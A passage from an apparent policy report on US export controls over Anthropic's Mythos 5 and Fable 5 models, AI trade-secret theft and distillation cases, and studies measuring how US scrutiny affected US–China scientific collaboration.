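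Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter said that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong hands, and that suitable safeguards were in place. Reddie (2026) reported that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version designed for the public, so for four days nobody could use it, although selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

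Lutnick confirmed that the government had lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for official testing.

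In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, a control meant to keep a capability from foreign rivals was triggered by something a Chinese model could already do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what the bypass had exposed so far. Officials may reasonably have worried about what a wider bypass would expose, because the underlying model can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

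### Was access to the models an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item subject to the regulations is too likely to reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

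The section on military intelligence fits the facts better than its critics acknowledge. Foreign intelligence services would plainly like a model that finds unknown security flaws, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk had a basis in public evidence. But concern about military intelligence in China or Russia does not explain why a Canadian paralegal would need a licence. The law firm found no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person.

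In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the use of the 2018 act. They noted that the act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had done either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said that officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

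The hardest legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Users send questions to a model running on Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but they never receive the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions on similar arrangements in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

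Commerce's best reply is probably that someone with enough access to Fable 5 might reproduce part of its ability without seeing its weights, through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparison with object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the EAR expressly allow Americans to give object code to foreigners in the United States. If the possibility of recovering the source does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering questions one.

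That comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules. It is less convincing as a basis for policy, because distillation may be much easier than recovering source code from a large program, and because a hacker can use a model's abilities directly without copying anything. The EAR developed in response to the danger that foreigners would learn how to make something, whereas a hosted model lets them use a capability without learning how it works. Congress has good reason to cover that kind of use, though the argument that it already has is weak.

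The Harvard essay also discusses a narrower theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. If a model explains how to build a controlled item, the answer may be technology, and giving it to a foreign user would be a release. This theory avoids the problem of access, but Commerce's letter did not rely on it. The letter named two whole models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone build.

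The essay's suggestion that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software is less convincing. Anyone could pay to ask Fable 5 questions, but Anthropic had never made the model itself available to copy and pass on.

### What has happened since

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue over the letter.

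The government gave up the controls but still claimed it could impose them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the administration's preferred procedure. Under that procedure, set out in an executive order of 2 June, developers may show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary, but after what happened to Anthropic, declining would be risky. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request, on the same day that Lutnick eased the controls.

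Kessler's evidence also left the basis for the decision unclear. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST does such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements may be compatible, since a well-protected model can still be dangerous if the protection fails, but outsiders cannot judge without seeing the assessment.

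Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS could define the capabilities that concern it and publish a temporary control-list entry that applies to every developer. A company could then check its model against the entry before release. Publishing an entry would take longer than sending a letter, which matters if the danger is real and immediate, but foreign customers would at least know which models they might lose access to.

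### Five things a researcher might share

A professor at an American university who works on testing AI systems might want to share five things with a colleague who is a Chinese citizen and works at a university in China that is not on the Entity List. For each, the questions are whether an exclusion puts it outside the EAR, whether its classification requires a licence for China, and whether the recipient or intended use requires one. The last column of the table covers the case where the colleague works at BAAI instead.

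| What the professor shares | Is it outside the EAR? | Licence for the unlisted university? | Licence for BAAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper posted online | Yes | No | No |
| An unpublished university result | Yes, if the professor is free to publish it and intends to | No | No |
| Unreleased test code | Only if it comes from open research and is meant for publication | Usually no, depending on its classification | Yes, if the code is to stay private |
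| A company's proprietary weights | No | On paper yes, for models above the 2025 threshold; otherwise probably no | Yes |
| Access to a hosted model | Disputed | Probably no, but unclear | Unclear |

Because the paper is published, the professor can email it to anyone and discuss its contents. Discussing details that the paper left out requires a separate exclusion from export controls.

The unpublished result qualifies as fundamental research if the professor intends to publish it and has accepted no restrictions. The rule on manuscripts also allows the professor to send a draft to a Chinese co-author. This changes if a company paid for the work and can forbid publication. Even if the work looks academic, the professor should check the funding contract before sending anything, because the fundamental research exclusion depends on its terms.

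Code that tests whether a model will deceive its users is outside the EAR if the professor plans to release it with a paper. But researchers often have a good reason to keep such tests private, since a developer could train a model on published questions and make the results meaningless. If the professor decides to keep the code private, it becomes subject to the EAR. It would probably be EAR99, and the professor could send it to the unlisted university without a licence unless there was reason to expect a forbidden use, such as military intelligence. Sending it to BAAI would require a licence. Code that tests hacking skills needs closer checking, because the control list has entries for some intrusion software.

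The weights are the most sensitive item. Sharing them without the company's agreement may be trade-secret theft, whatever the export rules require. Even if the company agrees, entry 4E091 still requires a licence for closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations. The government has said it will not enforce this requirement, but a careful lawyer would tell the professor to apply anyway. No comparable entry covers closed models trained with fewer operations, and sharing their weights with an unlisted university probably requires no licence unless BIS has sent the company a letter about them.

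The law is least certain on access to a hosted model. Under BIS's older opinions, the professor could let the colleague query a model on an American server without exporting anything. The June letter took the opposite position for two models, and although the government has lifted that order, neither BIS nor a court has said which view is correct. The developer's terms may forbid access from China in any case. If the login lets the colleague copy the weights from the server, the professor has in effect handed them over, because the EAR treat knowingly sharing a password to controlled technology like sharing the technology itself.

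The answers are mostly the same if the colleague is visiting the professor's laboratory in the United States. Showing the colleague source code or controlled technology there is a deemed export to China, and the same exclusions apply. The deemed-export rule does not apply if the colleague has a green card.

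## Theft and copying at AI companies

Export controls govern what an American AI company may send or show to people in China, but they don't stop someone from taking it without permission. Such theft is feared mainly because it would let a rival skip much of the expense of building a leading model, which takes enormous computing power and many failed experiments. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, described China to the House committee on China as a "fast-following adversary" in AI. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump.

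### What someone could take

| What someone takes | Usual route | What the taker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A break-in, or an insider with access | Chips to run the model |
| Chip and system designs | An insider or departing employee who copies files | Engineers, factories and time |
| Training methods | A departing employee's memory, or an overheard conversation | Chips, data and skilled staff |
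| Model outputs | Distillation through customer accounts | A capable model of their own to train |

Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most valuable item, because whoever has them can run the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, and copying it out at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days. A company that limits the flow of data out of its network therefore has a fair chance of noticing the theft.

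Training methods are harder to protect. An engineer can remember a better way of filtering data and explain it to a new employer in an afternoon. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. If the old employer sues, a court has to separate the company's secrets from the engineer's own skill.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details of those discussions but no code. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

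### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The files contained plans for the machines that train AI models rather than the models themselves. They described Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card.

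Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Ding pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. They also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

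Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The defence argued that he had never used the documents for his start-up or the Chinese government. On 29 January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

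The judge, Vince Chhabria, had doubted the espionage charges from early on. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The evidence of a link to the Chinese state came largely from Ding's sales material. In presentations, he cited China's national AI policies, and in late 2023 he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing power up to international standards. But he had uploaded the files months earlier, and Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already meant to benefit a Chinese state body then, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

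On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

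That distinction is debatable. A government benefits from the better computers it buys, and a founder who promises to improve the country's computing power presumably knows that. But if hoping to sell to the state were enough for economic espionage, almost any theft by a Chinese technology entrepreneur could qualify, since the state is a large customer and openly promotes AI. The Justice Department is appealing.

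On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count had carried up to ten years. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

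In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property, which lets the executive branch impose penalties without a jury. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI came from long-term research, investment and open cooperation, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding's case does not refute that account, because although the jury found that he took the designs, nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese company built a working system from them.

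### Other cases, with and without a link to China

Other recent cases allegedly linked to China concern hardware. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Smuggling finished machines requires buyers and shipping papers rather than access to research.

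One recent case at an AI company has no alleged link to China. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room. The company used its own models to help trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national, and dismissed him. OpenAI said it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and he pleaded not guilty.

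In November prosecutors also said that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, and that he had ties to the Saudi government (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January.

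In another case, this one involving Iran, prosecutors in February 2026 charged two sisters who had worked at Google, and the husband of one of them, with stealing processor secrets. The Google secrets concerned the chip in its Pixel phones rather than AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). After Google's security systems detected the married sister moving files, she and her husband allegedly spent months photographing computer screens instead. The night before the couple traveled to Iran, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen, which were opened on one of her devices during the trip, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The charges remain unproven.

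American companies also accuse one another. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) describes a legal fight between Apple and OpenAI that also concerns engineers who changed employers. Much of the know-how that leaves an AI company probably goes to a nearby competitor.

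### Distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, which doesn't require stealing any files. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running such campaigns against its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

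| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic does not sell access in China. It said the developers had used commercial services that resell access through large networks of accounts, so when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and that DeepSeek employees had disguised their access. The White House has since accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

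DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025, when it published a paper in *Nature* on its R1 reasoning model. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the model could have learned indirectly. This is plausible because such text is common online. DeepSeek's answer does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

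Anthropic's figures measure traffic but not how much anyone learned from it. Outsiders cannot check how the company linked accounts to developers, and some of the traffic may have been ordinary use by Chinese programmers, who also like Claude. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, which is probably too little to explain a large model's general ability, although a model can learn a good deal from well-chosen examples of reasoning. The case against MiniMax looks stronger because of its volume of traffic and its quick switch to the new model.

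*USA* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, notes that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of trade-secret theft. A company that sells answers to any customer will struggle to call them secret. It can argue that the customer broke the terms of use, but enforcing a contract against a company in China is slow and uncertain.

None of this requires scientific exchange through visas, joint papers or American colleagues. A distiller needs accounts, money and a way to hide its location. Researchers at Google described the method in a well-known paper in 2015, so keeping Chinese students out of American laboratories now would not remove China's access to it. Account checks and limits on suspicious use are much more likely to work.

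### What former officials told Congress

The House Intelligence Committee heard from four former officials on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security for President George W. Bush, said that China's main intelligence service would now be looking at the companies building the most advanced AI models. He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because private companies hold many important secrets. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that years of focusing on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.

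Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that AI could help detect human spies. He also criticised the Trump administration for easing controls on chip sales to China and called for tougher action against smuggling. Seth Jones of CSIS said that many individual states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one it ordered for quantum research.

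The request for more help is reasonable, because the FBI can sometimes find out whether a foreign intelligence officer is paying an employee, which a company cannot easily do. But the witnesses' evidence was mostly general. In its account of the hearing, Defense One mentions no newly discovered Chinese spy at an AI company, and McMaster put spies and researchers in the same category, much as Christopher Wray had in 2018.

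### How the companies have responded

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek's success early that year. Employees had to check whether a colleague had clearance for a project before discussing it in the office. The company kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, required fingerprint checks for certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. Even so, Alfozan allegedly entered a room he had no permission to use, which then had no camera.

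Anthropic announced stricter protection for its most capable models in May 2025. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the models' weights, and requires more than one person to approve access to the weights. These measures are well suited to protecting weights, but they would do little against an engineer who remembers a training method and nothing against a customer who distils the model.

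In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on use in China to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half Chinese-owned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. The ownership rule bars Chinese companies from buying access through subsidiaries in places like Singapore, as they could before, but it cannot stop buyers who hide who they are, as the alleged distillers did.

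The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had increased their vetting of employees and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. The companies have published little about these checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether they focus on conduct, such as an undisclosed second job, or on where someone was born.

American law limits the second approach. Employers may not reject people because of their national origin, and export rules do not generally justify turning away non-citizens who have a permanent right to work. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-control checks discriminated against such workers. Engineers on temporary visas have less legal protection and may also have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

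### Employees of Chinese origin

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2025. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was the company's public statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation. He did not think most colleagues agreed with those statements, and he did not accuse the company of treating him as a suspect. His departure shows that a policy aimed at Chinese customers can also drive away a Chinese employee, though one resignation does not prove a wider exodus.

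American companies have a lot to lose if others follow him. The New York Times reported that seven of the eleven researchers Meta named in 2025 as the first members of its Superintelligence Lab were born in China. Treating Chinese birth as a warning sign would put those seven under suspicion but miss the defendants in the OpenAI and Pixel cases, who are Saudi and Iranian.

Ding's conduct was a more useful warning sign for Google. He moved confidential files to a personal account for about a year, ran a company that competed for the same technology, and allegedly had a colleague fake his presence at work. Google could check every employee for such conduct, and those checks would have been just as relevant to the Pixel case.

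### Do the losses run through open research?

Ding copied internal files that Google had given him access to as an employee. Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder in a closed conference room, and the alleged distillers used customer accounts. None of these cases began with a published paper, a university collaboration or a meeting about AI safety, so they offer almost no support for restricting open research to prevent such losses. They do support better security inside companies and better checks on customers.

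Court cases are an incomplete guide to what AI companies lose, because some losses are easier to detect than others. Google could trace Ding's uploads, but there is usually no record of what an engineer says about a training method over dinner at a conference. Meetings can also help intelligence officers find recruits, as Xu Yanjun's invitation to the GE engineer showed. Company employees therefore have reason to be careful about what they discuss and who is paying for the trip. These concerns apply much less to academics who work only on published methods, because they have few company secrets to give away.

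## What the scrutiny did to research, measured

Economists and sociologists have used publication records, CVs and surveys to measure what American scrutiny did to science. Most find that the researchers most exposed to the scrutiny lost between 6% and 11% of their output or citations. They disagree about which country lost more, and little of their evidence comes from AI research. Almost no figures exist for the harm the scrutiny prevented.

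### Separating the scrutiny from other causes

Exchange with China would probably have weakened after 2018 even if the FBI had not interviewed any professors. The pandemic kept most foreign visitors out of China from 2020 until early 2023. Chinese universities were offering emigrants well-funded posts, and Beijing was giving foreign partners less priority. China's five-year plan for 2016–20 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the next two plans did not, according to the Quincy Institute. The United States also tightened visa rules for Chinese graduate students in 2018 and 2020.

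Researchers try to isolate the effect of the scrutiny by comparing scientists exposed to it with similar scientists who were not, before and after it began. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if the two groups' outcomes would have followed parallel trends without the scrutiny.

### American scientists with partners in China

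In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues used this method to study the effect of NIH's inquiries. They compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 scientists who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but with nobody in China up to 2018.

Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so both groups' figures fell. The comparison group averaged 114 citations for a year's papers in 2015–18 and 48 in 2019–21, a drop of 58%. The group with Chinese partners went from 384 to 147. A 58% drop would have left it with about 161, so its figure was roughly 9% lower than if it had matched the comparison group. After adjusting for each scientist's earlier record and for Asian heritage, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5%. The number of biomedical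 papers these scientists published fell by only about 2%, but other researchers cited their work less. The data cannot show whether the work got worse or others became reluctant to cite it.

The loss reached far beyond the people NIH investigated. Publicly known cases involved 214 scientists by July 2021, too few to explain a fall across 35,000. Universities with known cases did no worse than others. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed the laboratory. Others had faced no inquiry but avoided new projects with Chinese partners, because any mistake in reporting the projects might lead to one. Giving up lawful activity for fear of investigation or punishment is called a chilling effect. As a result, some of these scientists lost access to equipment in Chinese laboratories and a way to recruit good students.

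The main doubt about this study is how much of the effect came from the pandemic. Jia and colleagues point out that the gap between the groups began to close in 2019, before the virus spread, but most citations to a 2019 paper arrive in 2020 or later, which weakens this evidence. They also found larger losses in fields with more US–China collaboration, but China's closed borders would also have hurt those fields most. Losses were also larger where NIH supplied more of the money, which closed borders alone would not explain. Leaving out papers about COVID made no difference. The scrutiny probably reduced these scientists' influence, though perhaps by less than 10%.

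### Chinese researchers with American partners

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) dealt better with the pandemic problem. It compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. Both groups worked in China, so they went through the same lockdowns and changes in Chinese policy.

After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by about 6% relative to the second group's, and its papers in the top 5% of journals fell by about 9%, though its total number of papers fell by only about 1%. These researchers replaced their American co-authors with less accomplished ones, judging by their citations. The most cited third of researchers lost far more than the rest, probably because they had worked with Americans who were hard to replace.

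Chinese authors' output in top journals also fell by about four times as much as the American share of authorship implied. By that measure, losing Americans who made up a quarter of a paper's authors would reduce the Chinese author's output by a quarter of a paper. The larger fall is what one would expect if most of those papers could not have been written without the Americans.

Aghion and colleagues attribute the damage to the China Initiative, but their method captures the combined effect of every American restriction that began around 2018, including NIH's inquiries, and cannot separate one from another. They also acknowledge that Li and Wang (2024), using a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect.

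Their national estimate is much less reliable. They calculate that without the initiative, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 60,000. This assumes that American policy caused the entire national decline in joint work, and that each lost collaboration reduced output as much as it did for researchers who depended heavily on Americans. Even on this estimate, China's output of top-journal papers kept rising.

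### Students and citations

The working paper *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2025) uses data that end in 2019 to avoid the effects of the pandemic. It draws on the online CVs of 129,223 people who had started doctorates in science and engineering around the world, and uses names to identify those of Chinese ethnicity. From 2016, Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university, relative to other students. About 24% of all students in the sample went to the United States, so this was a fall of roughly 15%. Among graduates of the highest-ranked universities, the fall was 5.7 points.

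Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. More Chinese students went to Britain and other English-speaking countries instead. Better universities in China do not seem to explain the loss, because students did not stay home in greater numbers. Chinese graduates of American universities also became about 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States.

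They then examined what scientists cite. In 2.1 million papers by teams in China, the share of references to American work fell relative to the share going to British work, most of all for recent, influential papers. Relative to British teams, American teams cited Chinese research as much as before. Researchers in China who had relied on American papers kept up their output. In the United States, ethnically Chinese researchers became 8% to 11% less productive than similar colleagues and 10% more likely to stop publishing. The study's first draft put the productivity loss at up to 6%, as Fortune (2024) reported, so the estimate depends a good deal on how the team calculates it.

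These changes began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, which makes it hard to blame counterintelligence for them. Flynn and colleagues think the cause was a hostile climate more than any single policy. Their evidence is that the effects extended to ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and to people with Chinese surnames but Western given names, and that Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. They also cite earlier research that found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students in this period. If they are right, ending one programme or correcting one form would recover only part of the loss. The count of missing students is rough because CVs that people choose to post online over-represent active researchers.

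Aghion and colleagues found a loss of output in China, while Flynn and colleagues found no clear loss. The two results are compatible because Flynn's team studied researchers who read and cited American papers, which they could still do, whereas Aghion's team studied those who had worked with Americans in person. Aghion's data also run two years longer.

### Departures and fear

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tracked scientists with Chinese surnames through the addresses on their papers. The version published in the journal PNAS in 2023 drew on more than 200 million papers. It found 19,955 such scientists who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI). The number leaving each year rose from 900 to 2,621, with a 75% increase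 after the China Initiative began. The share of those leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

This study has no comparison group, and departures were already rising before 2018. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7% a year before the initiative and 20% a year after it began. That would put around 800 of the 2021 departures above the earlier trend, and the pandemic and Chinese job offers must account for some of those. Chinese recruitment cannot explain the whole rise, because departures to other countries also rose, from about 470 to 865. A raw count also rises when there are more Chinese scientists in the United States. Xie and colleagues say that those who have returned to China are a very small share of the total.

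They also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Does not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worries about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Has thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
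| Wants to avoid applying for federal grants (of those who have had one) | 45% |
| Is afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wants to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. That fear was reasonable when prosecutors had just spent a year pursuing Chen over an omission that the Energy Department did not mind. But the sample was not random, and frightened people had more reason to respond. Xie and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the harm. Among respondents who felt unsafe, 67% named government investigations and 65% named anti-Asian violence, so the survey measures more than the effect of the China Initiative.

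Scientists who think about leaving may not leave. A 2021 survey of 1,949 scientists at leading American universities, cited by Aghion and colleagues, recorded what respondents had done. Of those whose recent research involved China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly. About three-fifths of that group, or roughly one in ten of the scientists who had worked with China, gave the China Initiative as a reason.

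### Joint papers, and what is known about AI

Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner of the Quincy Institute report that joint US–China papers were still nearly 20% below their 2017 peak in 2024. Over the same years, American papers with EU co-authors rose by 21% and those with Indian co-authors nearly doubled, so American scientists were not withdrawing from international collaboration as a whole. Aghion and colleagues found that the share of European co-authors on Chinese papers also kept rising. Neither the pandemic nor Beijing's turn inwards easily explains a decline between these two countries alone. This doesn't show that the China Initiative started the decline, because the programme began only after the 2017 peak. ASPI, an Australian security think tank, found in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that joint research in technologies governments consider critical peaked later, in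 2019. The United States is still China's largest research partner in those fields.

Simon and Wagner also picked out research topics where joint work changed most over a decade.

| Topic | Change in joint papers |
|---|---|
| Genetic associations and epidemiology | +78% |
| Liver disease | +56% |
| Seismic imaging | +42% |
| Urban transport | −46% |
| Water treatment by advanced oxidation | −46% |
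| Topic modelling (software that sorts texts by subject) | −51% |
| Advanced wireless communication | −54% |
| Advanced neural network applications | −54% |

They infer that the two countries are separating in strategically sensitive fields. The figures for wireless technology and for neural networks, the basis of modern AI, fit that view. But security concerns are a poor explanation for the fall in work on water treatment and city transport. Topics also go out of fashion, as topic modelling did when language models replaced it for many uses. The table would be more convincing if it also showed how American work with Europe changed on the same topics.

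Other evidence on AI is thin. Xie and colleagues found that engineering and computer science faculty were much more likely than others to consider avoiding federal grants, apparently because they were more afraid of doing research. The number of scientists in those fields returning to China each year was three to five times its 2005–10 level by 2018 and five to six times by 2021. One of them was Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who went on to lead Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Jia and colleagues studied only life scientists. Aghion and colleagues list materials science, energy and chemical engineering among the hardest-hit fields, but not computer science. Their measure may understate losses in AI because it counts papers in top journals, and AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences.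 There is not enough data to apply the 6% or 10% estimates to AI laboratories.

A recent experiment avoids confounding from events that coincided with the scrutiny, such as the pandemic and job offers from China. Furnas, Jia, Roberts and Wang (2026) asked American policymakers and foreign policy experts to judge a proposed research collaboration with either China or Germany. Among the 1,249 participants, 28% gave unconditional support to the Chinese version and 68% to the German one, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*. Scientists also rated the Chinese version lower, including Asian American scientists and those who had worked with China before. But the experiment measures opinions about a hypothetical project, and some of the extra caution about China may be justified.

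### What the scrutiny may have prevented

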